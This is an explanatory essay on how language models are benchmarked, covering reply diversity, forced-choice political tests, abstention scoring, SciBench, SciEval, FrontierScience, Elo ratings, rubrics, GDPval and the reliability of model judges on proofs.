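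Variety is easy for a model that writes nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × qualityᵢ

The sum runs over the k replies. newᵢ is 1 if reply i differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, quality runs from 1 to 10, and p is the chance that the user asks for another reply, which the paper sets at 0.8. Suppose one model gives the same reply of quality 8 ten times, while another gives ten different replies of quality 6. The repetitive model scores about 1.8 and the varied one scores 6. Ordinary benchmarks measure the case where the user only ever reads one reply, so p is 0 and the repetitive model scores higher, 8 to 6.

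The tiny Llama falls to 2.81 on the combined score, below the 3.39 of its much larger relative, so much of its variety was worthless. But another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had the highest score of all 20 models at 4.63, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 3.77. Of those two Gemma models, the smaller is the better choice for someone who wants several ideas.

The shortage of variety depends partly on the prompt. When the team showed models earlier answers and asked for a different one, all three models tested this way roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Those models could produce varied answers but didn't do so by default. It is also unclear how much variety users want. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who asks which car to buy may prefer the same recommendation each time.

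Jiang and colleagues found repetition between models as well as within them. They collected 50 replies per query from each of 25 models and compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and randomly paired replies scored 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models to the same query averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

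Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this last comparison is too easy. Two metaphors about time resemble each other because they share a form and a subject, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They therefore measured the similarity between replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller.

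Their count of metaphors is more informative than the embeddings. Across 15 newer models, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river. People have also made this comparison since antiquity, and neither team collected a human baseline for these prompts, so it is unknown whether the replies are unusually repetitive.

Grading replies one at a time also hides a lack of variety. An examiner who grades essays this way would miss repetition across a model's essays, and Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of 67 recent benchmark papers judged only a single or best reply. The examiner could catch the repetition by reading ten essays from the same model side by side. That wouldn't help on a question with one right answer, because any real variety would consist of errors.

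### Opinions that no option expresses

Researchers who want to know a model's political leanings often give it the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent can agree or disagree, strongly or not, with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language models, 10 of which told the model it had to pick an option.

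Röttger and colleagues dropped that instruction and gave ten models only the statements and the options. Three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one 75.8% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid responses. The model argued for both sides in 63% of them, argued for one side in 22%, and refused to answer in only 6%. A reader could have learned something from most of these responses, but the questionnaire had no way to record them.

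They also asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write about each statement, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when answering the questionnaire but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, which suggests that at least one of the formats pushes models in a particular direction, though the experiment doesn't show which.

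Free-text answers weren't stable either. GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 statements depending on how the prompt was worded, compared with 23 in multiple choice. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so they don't show what the models would have written if allowed to hedge. This is decent evidence that a forced choice is a poor guide to what a model writes, but it comes from two models that are now old.

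Forced-choice testing has continued despite the criticism. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same questionnaire and defends it as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, partly because models lean the same way on various political tests. Röttger and colleagues' data give this some support. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under ten rewordings of the question, though their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Agreement between questionnaires is weaker support if every test compared is multiple choice, as with D-GEN's two versions of MMLU.

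### Declining to answer

Sometimes the best response is "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers partly blame how benchmarks score answers.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and nine gave no credit for declining. The nine also include SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software fixes work, so the problem extends beyond exams.

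*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate: of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, so a test that counted only correct answers would have given them the same score. But their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which means Grok 4 answered about 39% of all the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%.

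Newer models still differ widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, so OpenAI evidently found a way to reduce guessing. But a low rate alone proves little. The lowest in the September list was 1%, for a model with only a billion parameters, which presumably declined almost everything it couldn't answer. On the combined index, GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1, 44 to 43, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

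### What a better scoring rule can mend

Defenders of fixed formats have a good reply on abstention: the fault lies in the scoring rule, so the questions can stay. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost w points and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × w

points from answering, which is above zero only when p > w / (1 + w). An examiner who wants answers only above some confidence t should therefore set the penalty at w = t / (1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose this rule and would print t in the instructions, so that every model knows the terms. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

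Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40. The second guesses at random on those 40 and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
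| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |

A penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer cancels the average gain from blind guessing on four options. A model that can rule out one option still gains from guessing, because it has a one in three chance of being right and earns 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point on average. That may be acceptable, since ruling out an option takes some knowledge.

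Training results show how much the scoring rule matters. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. The trained model, a version of Qwen3-8B, declined 27.5% of GPQA questions, and accuracy on the questions answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. It therefore got about 44% of all questions right, which an ordinary leaderboard would show as a drop of about five points. But if the original model attempted nearly every question, wrong answers fell from about 51% of all questions to 28%, and a penalty of more than roughly a quarter of a point per wrong answer would put the trained model ahead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly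 in larger models.

Some testers have already changed their rules. Artificial Analysis adds an option to decline to the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its main index gives 10% of the weight to factual accuracy and 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for decades.

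Other faults are harder to repair this way. Examiners could accept both "accomplished" and "proud" as Ash's feeling, and a political questionnaire could add a neutral option. But Röttger and colleagues found that the responses that didn't fit the options were too varied and nuanced for even a longer list to capture easily. A penalty also doesn't fix the microscopy questions, which still never require the model to design an experiment.

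Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for testing comprehension and checking facts. For other tasks, they suggest having the model justify its choice in writing, which tests explanation but requires a person or program to grade the prose. They also suggest removing the options and having the model give a short answer, which is easier to grade because graders can still compare it with a reference answer.

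## The case for free answers checked against a key: SciBench and SciEval

Taking the answer options away stops a model from guessing among them, and a program can still compare its answer with a stored one. People who favor this compromise usually also replace school questions with college problems that take many steps. They want a test that is nearly as cheap and objective as MMLU but a model can't pass without solving the problems.

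Longer problems distinguish models better because errors build up. If a solution takes n steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it reaches the right answer with probability qⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step would score 97% on three-step problems and 86% on fifteen-step problems. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 86% and 46%. The final answer to a long calculation can therefore be good evidence of whether the ungraded steps were right.

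### SciBench

SciBench, first released in 2023, applies this idea to university science. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They chose books whose problems were hard to extract as text, which lowers the chance that models had seen them in training. Many of the problems require calculus or differential equations, whereas GSM8K requires only arithmetic.

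The team chose problems whose answer is a single number so that a program could score the responses. They converted exact expressions to decimals, so √2/π became 0.450, and accepted any response within 5% of the reference answer. When a textbook problem had several parts, they either kept only the first part or made each part a separate problem.

In one problem in the set, salt water flows into and drains out of a tank. The student has to set up an equation, solve it, and find when the amount of salt comes within 2% of its final value. The textbook's solution states the assumption that salt is neither created nor destroyed, derives the equation from the rates of flow, and compares the result with physical intuition. The answer key contains only the final answer, (ln 50)/0.03, or about 130.4 minutes. A response with that number gets full credit even if it never sets up the equation, which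 the question explicitly asks for.

Wang and colleagues open their paper with a problem about the Planck distribution, which describes how much energy a warm body gives off at each wavelength. The problem asks for the ratio of the energy at 450 nanometers (blue light) to that at 700 nanometers (red light), at a temperature of 298 kelvin, or about 25 °C. The formula is

ratio = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

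where λ₁ is the blue wavelength, λ₂ the red one, T the temperature, and h, c and k are physical constants. The first factor is (700/450)⁵, or about 9.1. The exponents are about 69.0 for red and 107.3 for blue, so the second factor is roughly e^(−38.3), or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The product is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which means that a body at room temperature gives off almost no blue light.

GPT-4, told to reason step by step, wrote the correct formula but got the energy at 450 nanometers wrong by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵ and gave the ratio as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, about twice the right value. When the researchers had it write a Python program for the arithmetic, it put the blue wavelength in the numerator instead of the denominator and answered 3.95 × 10³³, which scores zero, as does the first answer.

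A physics teacher would probably give the first solution most of the marks, and would deduct some from a solution that left out both −1 terms. SciBench wouldn't deduct any for that omission. With exponents this large, the terms make no visible difference, so the wrong formula also gives 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

SciBench makes guessing much less likely to succeed. The prompt gives the unit, which includes the power of ten, so in the Planck problem the model only has to supply the 2.10. If reference answers are spread evenly between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, a blind guess has a chance of log₁₀(1.05/0.95), or about 4%, of landing within 5% of the answer, compared with 25% on a question with four options. A model that can solve 60% of the problems and guesses at the rest would score about 62% on SciBench and 70% on MMLU. The weakest model in the study, LLaMA-2-7B, scored about 1% without solved examples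 in its prompt.

GPT-4 had the best average on the problems without figures, 43.22%, when given a few solved examples in the prompt and Python for the arithmetic. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored only 28% in that setting but beat GPT-4 by 41% to 34% when neither had examples or code. The order of the two best models thus depended on the prompt, even though the problems had no answer options.

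Wang and colleagues also compiled 103 questions from seven university exams in data mining, machine learning and differential equations. Graders followed the instructors' rubrics, so a partly correct solution could earn partial credit. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 averaged 51.57% over the seven exams and 28.52% on the textbook problems. (The paper also gives an exam average of 57.54%, but its scores for the individual exams match 51.57%.) Partial credit may explain some of the difference, but the questions were not the same, and some of the exam questions were multiple choice or true-false. GPT-4 was still well behind the students. In data mining, it scored 64% on the midterm and 43% on the final, while the students averaged 80% and 73%.

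A wrong final number doesn't show where a solution failed, so the team looked for the errors afterwards. Two college students marked the faulty line in wrong solutions by GPT-3.5, and the team condensed 112 of these notes into ten skills, including spatial perception, causal reasoning and calculation. GPT-3.5 then labeled each wrong solution with the skill it seemed to lack. Step-by-step reasoning cut the share of errors attributed to calculation from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share for causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. Part of that rise is automatic, because each wrong solution gets only one label, so a smaller share for calculation means a larger share for the other skills.

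The labels are also unreliable. Two annotators accepted 123 of the 151 they checked, about 81%. One printed example asks for the wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light. The model got it wrong because an arithmetic mistake made its momentum 30 times too large. The classifier instead attributed the error to the model's use of the relativistic formula for momentum and labeled it as causal reasoning. That formula isn't necessary at this speed, but it changes the momentum by only about 0.005%.

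### SciEval

Most of *SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) is multiple choice, though people often mention it together with SciBench. It contains about 18,000 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, sorted into four abilities matched to the levels of Bloom's taxonomy: basic knowledge, knowledge application, scientific calculation and research ability.

Their main source was Socratic, a website where users ask and answer study questions. Most of the questions were open-ended, which Sun and colleagues found hard to grade, so they had GPT-4 make them multiple choice by shortening each reference answer and inventing three wrong ones. They then checked the results by hand. This is odd, because they had criticized earlier benchmarks for relying on objective questions alone. The microscopy questions in MicroVQA later went through the same conversion. In one sample item from SciEval, the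 model has to pick the number of atoms in 3.5 moles of arsenic from four options, without explanation.

The "research ability" level sounds closest to open-ended work, since Sun and colleagues say it covers framing problems, designing experiments and summarizing findings. In the fixed part of the test, however, this level has no physics or chemistry questions and exactly 1,000 in biology. These appear to be the 1,000 questions the team took from PubMedQA, an existing set in which the model reads the abstract of a biomedical paper and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. Such questions are a reasonable test of reading, but they don't require the model to design anything.

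SciEval guards against memorization better. A script generates its "dynamic" physics questions by putting new numbers into a stored formula and calculating the answer, so the team can issue a new version whenever the old one might have leaked into training data. The dynamic chemistry questions draw on a public database of molecules and, unlike the physics questions, ask for free answers, such as a molecular weight. GPT-4 got only 11% of them exactly right. On the 890 physics questions, which have four options each, it scored 26%, about the same as chance. It scored 51% when the prompt included three solved examples, and 18% when the prompt instead told it to reason step by step.

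Only one small part of SciEval requires longer answers. Sun and colleagues took twelve experiments from university laboratory courses, asked open questions about the principle, procedure and results of each, and graded the responses by hand. GPT-4 scored 93.31 on these questions and 73.93 on the fixed set of mostly multiple-choice questions. The other three models tested on both parts also did better on the experiments, by 21 to 29 points.

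So an open format isn't always harder. Multiple choice tends to be easier for people, but the content of the questions can easily outweigh that advantage. Experiments in introductory courses follow procedures that many textbooks describe, and a human grader can give credit for a partly right answer. The models explained principles and designed procedures well, but their high scores hide much weaker analysis of results, where a textbook helps least.

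The experiments clearly separated some models, with Baidu's ERNIE Bot scoring 61 and iFLYTEK's SparkDesk 34. Two Claude models ranked in the opposite order from their ranking on the fixed questions, but with only twelve experiments and a gap of less than two points, that reversal could be chance.

### Where newer models stand

Both sets of scores are out of date because GPT-4 dates from early 2023, but newer tests of the same general kind cover later models. On SciBench's 177 problems with figures, the best result was 13.8%, from a GPT-4 that received a caption and extracted text in place of the image. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026) reports 55.5% for GPT-5's thinking mode in ChatGPT on 137 college-level materials science problems with figures. The comparison is loose because the problems differ and GPT-5 could see the figures. *SciEvalKit* (2025), a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence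 Laboratory that is unrelated to SciEval, scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro near 90 on general tests but below 60 on scientific ones.

Two tests from December 2025 go further by combining questions that have an answer key with tasks that don't fit one. *HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 8,735 tasks in five levels that follow a researcher's work. A model starts with basic facts, then extracts and translates text from papers, answers questions about a paper, writes a literature review, and analyzes data to make a discovery. GPT-5 scored 69.17% at the first level, which is multiple choice, and 24.75% at the last, where it had to write a program whose output met set criteria.

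That drop doesn't necessarily come from leaving multiple choice, because the levels don't rise steadily in difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65% on the basic facts, 96% on questions about papers it received as text, and 14% on discovery. The discovery tasks can also be checked. In one, the model had to map five-year warm spells, meaning periods when the temperature at a place stayed above 280 kelvin. Its program ran without errors, but it required every latitude to be that warm at the same time, so the map was all zeros. Checking the output is enough to catch this mistake, without reading the code.

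The literature reviews are the only long texts in HiSciBench. A model judge, a language model that scores responses without a reference answer, gave GPT-5's reviews 4.99 out of 5, yet Zhang and colleagues could verify only 19.3% of their references. SurveyX, a specialized system, had a lower quality score of 4.61, but 71.4% of its references were verifiable. Whether a cited paper exists is a question with one right answer, and checking it exposed a serious fault that had hardly affected the judge's score. This is a strong argument for keeping answer keys wherever they fit. However, reviews and discovery tasks together make up only 134 of the 8,735 tasks, so they would barely affect a plain average over all tasks.

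### FrontierScience: short answers and research tasks side by side

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a test graded against an answer key with one graded by rubrics. The first, Olympiad, has 100 published questions written by former medalists and coaches of international science olympiads. The second, Research, has 60 published tasks written by scientists, each designed to take at least three to five hours.

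An Olympiad question has a short answer, but it needn't be a number. One physics answer is the formula −R(1 + 5α/12), which gives the position of a small mass that orbits with two larger ones, and one biology answer is the phrase "RNA polymerase elongation rate". GPT-5 checks whether each response is equivalent to the reference answer, a method called answer matching. This removes one of SciBench's main restrictions, since the key can include formulas and phrases.

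GPT-5 also grades the Research tasks, using a ten-point rubric, and a response passes if it earns at least seven points. In the sample task in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the model must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye molecule affects the molecule's structure and behavior, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible. A response earns one point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over those atoms, or half a point for a vaguer mention of its limits. Another point requires a specific reaction that the question doesn't name. Parts of the rubric therefore work like small answer keys, and a well-argued response about a different synthesis would probably lose that point.

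GPT-5.2 was the best model overall when OpenAI released the test. In the table, all scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with Gemini 3 Pro's Olympiad score, come from the technology news site Dataconomy. Gemini 3 Pro's Research score comes from AI CERTs, a certification company.

| Model | Olympiad (short answers) | Research (rubric, pass at 7 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% |
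| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 17.5% |

The fall from 77% to 25% may not be due to grading alone, because the two parts also differ in topic, length and authors. The pass mark also exaggerates the difference. A model that earned six of the ten points on every Research task would score 0%.

Comparing models with one another is more useful, because every model faced the same questions and the same pass mark. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored a point apart on short answers, but GPT-5.2 passed twice as many Research tasks. This fits the view of answer-key critics that short-answer questions don't test a skill that research tasks need. With 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points if the models tend to fail the same tasks, so a gap of nearly 13 points is probably not just luck.

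GPT-5 graded every response, which complicates this because it may favor answers that resemble its own. It was also one of the models tested, and it tied the newer GPT-5.2 on the Research part. But OpenAI dropped or rewrote draft questions that its internal models handled well, which should put its own models at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say that model and human judgments didn't differ meaningfully under the rubrics, but they also call rubrics less objective than checking a single expression. Grading the same responses with another company's model would show how much of the gap depends on having GPT-5 as the judge.

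Some evidence here also supports short-answer tests. When GPT-5.2 spent more effort on reasoning, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the Research part. Both scores should rise if the two kinds of question draw on a common ability. But OpenAI's older model o3 did slightly worse on Research at high effort than at medium, so the link is imperfect.

Research scores have risen since then. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* (2026), a leaderboard page from May, lists Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. These models are all now at least a generation old, and their successors presumably do better.

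### What a key can't hold

Requiring a key affects which questions get into a test as well as how evaluators score them. SciBench selected for answers that were single numbers. FrontierScience's Olympiad part has more physics and chemistry than biology because it is easier to write physics and chemistry questions that end in a checkable expression. A biologist's explanation of why an experiment failed is as scientific as a calculated wavelength but much harder to store as a reference answer. A high score on such a test is therefore mostly evidence about the parts of science that end in a number, a formula or a short phrase.

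Within those parts, checking free answers against a key clearly improves on MMLU. The model has to find the method itself and carry it through many steps, and guessing helps little. Answer matching extends this approach to any question with a short, definite answer. But GSM8K already had no answer options and used much the same scoring rule, so SciBench improves on it with harder problems and more steps.

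The larger gap is in work where choosing the question is part of the task. OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience doesn't test whether a model can come up with genuinely new hypotheses, and Wang and colleagues describe this as an inherent limit of machine-graded question-and-answer tests. Even FrontierScience's Research tasks state the problem, and experts decide in advance what a good response contains. For a chemist who wants a model to calculate reaction energies, a SciBench score is far better evidence than an MMLU score. It is only slightly better evidence for a journal editor asking whether the model can write the discussion section of a paper, where the author has to decide which results matter and persuade a skeptical reader.

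## The case for grading whole pieces of work

The journal editor could have the model write the discussion section and send it to referees. The referees would judge the writing directly, so nobody would need to argue that a score on calculations predicts good writing. They could check whether the section led with the right result, admitted the study's weak points, and would persuade a skeptic, none of which an answer key can capture.

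A reader can also credit things that the author of the task didn't foresee. A chemist, for example, could recognize that an unexpected synthesis works even if no rubric mentions it. Graders can also keep comparing two reports however good both are, whereas MMLU scores stop at 100%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's test of professional work, points out that testers can replace the human report with a stronger one once models start to beat it.

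The weak point of grading whole pieces of work is that graders can be inconsistent. A program that compares 130.4 minutes with an answer key gives the same result every time, while two referees may well disagree about the same discussion section. If they disagree often enough, the test can't show which model is better, even though it measures the right skill.

### Votes turned into ratings

Pairwise voting is the easiest method for graders, who only have to say which of two responses is better. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects such votes from the public. Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, built an automated version called RWQ-Elo, partly because multiple-choice results didn't match the open-ended responses that models give in practice. They gathered 20,772 questions from real users, compared 24 models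 in pairs, and had GPT-4 pick the winners.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns wins and losses into ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A (its chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win) is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, so A should win 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. After each contest, A's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change. With K at 32, a favorite with a 100-point lead gains 11.5 points for winning and loses 20.5 for losing. The ratings settle once the predicted win rates match the actual ones. Testers can also fit all the ratings to all the votes at once, so the order of the contests doesn't matter.

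A rating only compares models with each other, so one model comes first even if every model on the list writes poor legal memos. A 100-point lead is also smaller than it may sound, since voters still prefer the lower-rated model about 36 times in 100.

### Rubrics and marking schemes

A rubric gives an absolute score instead. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of health advice, each task has its own list of criteria, some of which carry negative points. The grader decides which criteria the response meets, adds up their points, and divides by the total positive points available. Suppose the positive criteria total 15 points, and a response gains 10 for telling the patient to call an ambulance but loses 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. It scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%. Without the unsafe dose, it would have scored 67%.

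Mathematics competitions have used marking schemes of this kind for decades. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The contestant has to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number, and the seven points break down as follows:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
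- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

A proof that gets everything right except the last step earns at most 5, and one that stops after the second step earns at most 3. Merely naming a relevant theorem earns nothing. GSM8K's exact-match scoring can't make these distinctions, and this problem has no final answer to match.

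Each scheme follows one route to the proof, so Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat it as a guide and give full credit for other valid routes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable, which left graders with a doubtful scheme for about one problem in seven.

### Blind comparison by experts

GDPval tests models on realistic job tasks and scores them by expert preference. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a sales forecast or a slide deck. A model gets the same request and reference files. Another expert in that occupation sees the request, the files and the unlabeled products, then ranks the products and explains the ranking in writing. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert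 prefers its work to the professional's or calls a tie.

Each model attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, in 2025, with 47.6%. The experts' written explanations show why models lost, unlike the score or a list of right and wrong answers. Claude lost most often because it hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 followed them better but lost mainly on formatting.

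The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A loss also did not always mean the work was poor. When a second group of experts rated GPT-5 work that had lost, they judged it better than the human version about 23% of the time and bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Their most common verdict was that it was usable but weaker.

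### How far experts agree

Pairs of GDPval experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time, counting cases where only one of them called a tie as half an agreement. That is only 21 points above the 50% expected from two people flipping coins.

Scott's pi corrects for this:

pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 90% of essays and each passes 80% of them. If they passed essays at random at that rate, both would pass an essay 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and pi is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each grader had passed only half the essays, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a pi of 0.80.

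Patwardhan and colleagues prefer the raw figure because their graders can call ties, which standard chance-corrected statistics don't handle well. But chance agreement under their scoring can't fall below 50%, so 71% corresponds to a pi of at most about 0.42. Chance agreement also helps to explain why their experts agreed most about the weakest models. GPT-4o beat the human professional only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who each picked GPT-4o that often at random would agree on 78% of comparisons.

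Experts agree more about proofs. Ma and colleagues had five people with experience of top competitions grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. More than one person graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two graders were within a point of each other on 85% of 48 solutions and gave identical grades on 58%. Their weighted kappa, a relative of Scott's pi that penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.76.

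The difference between proofs and office work is unsurprising. A step in a proof either follows or doesn't, and the graders share a marking scheme, while the choice between two competent slide decks may be mostly a matter of taste.

### Model judges on proofs

Expert time is scarce, so testers would like a model to do the grading. On proofs, a model's average scores can closely match those of experts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, Google DeepMind's set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmark's grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human experts on the easier 30 problems and 0.93 on the harder 30.

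Another part of IMO-Bench gives a much worse impression. Models had to sort 1,000 individual proofs into four grades, each about equally common, without a reference solution. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, put 54% in the right category, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 44%, where guessing would get 25%. (On short answers, where Gemini only had to compare a response with a key, it disagreed with people on 9 of 800.)

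Luong and colleagues explain the contrast partly by averaging. If a grader's error on one proof is random and typically 2 points, its error on the average of 30 proofs is 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The range of models also matters, because expert scores on the harder problems ran from about 3% to 66%, and almost any sensible grader can tell such models apart. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

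The other explanation is that one grader had a reference solution and guidelines while the other had neither. Ma and colleagues tested this. When o3 graded proofs with no extra material, its scores were off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7 and too high by an average of 0.92. With the reference solution and the marking scheme, the average error fell to 0.96 and the scores were no longer too high on average. The scheme seems to matter more than the solution, since four of the six models tested had lower errors with the scheme alone than with both, and GPT-5's were about the same.

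Running the grader several times and combining the grades reduced the error to 0.93. This version, ProofGrader, is good enough to be useful for choosing between proofs. When it picked the best of 16 proofs of the same problem, its picks earned 4.14 points on average, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for the experts' own grades.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that university mathematics is harder for model judges. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1, as did seven model judges. A score of at least 0.9 is a pass and means the proof is complete apart from small gaps in the write-up. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the model judges, with agreement and Scott's pi calculated from their pass rates and error rates.

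| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Agreement with experts | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% | 0.22 |

Llama 4 Maverick agrees with the experts on three-quarters of the proofs, but a judge that passed every proof would agree on 68%, so its grades add very little. DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because the flawed proofs it passes partly offset the sound ones it rejects. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven judges, passes more than a third of the flawed proofs.

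A lenient judge can still rank models correctly. If p is the share of a model's proofs that are sound, GPT-5.2 Pro will pass about

0.91 × p + 0.38 × (1 − p)

of them. A model with 80% sound proofs would then score about 80%, and one with 50% would score about 65%. The order is right, but a gap of 30 points has shrunk to 16. A tester who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for p and recover the true gap. The random error grows by the same factor, however, so the tester needs roughly three times as many proofs for the same precision. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model and every subject.

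That assumption fails in QEDBench. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were about 0.15 too low, probably because those judges marked proofs down for omitting standard steps that experts accept without seeing them written out. A single correction for leniency would make these complex analysis scores less accurate.

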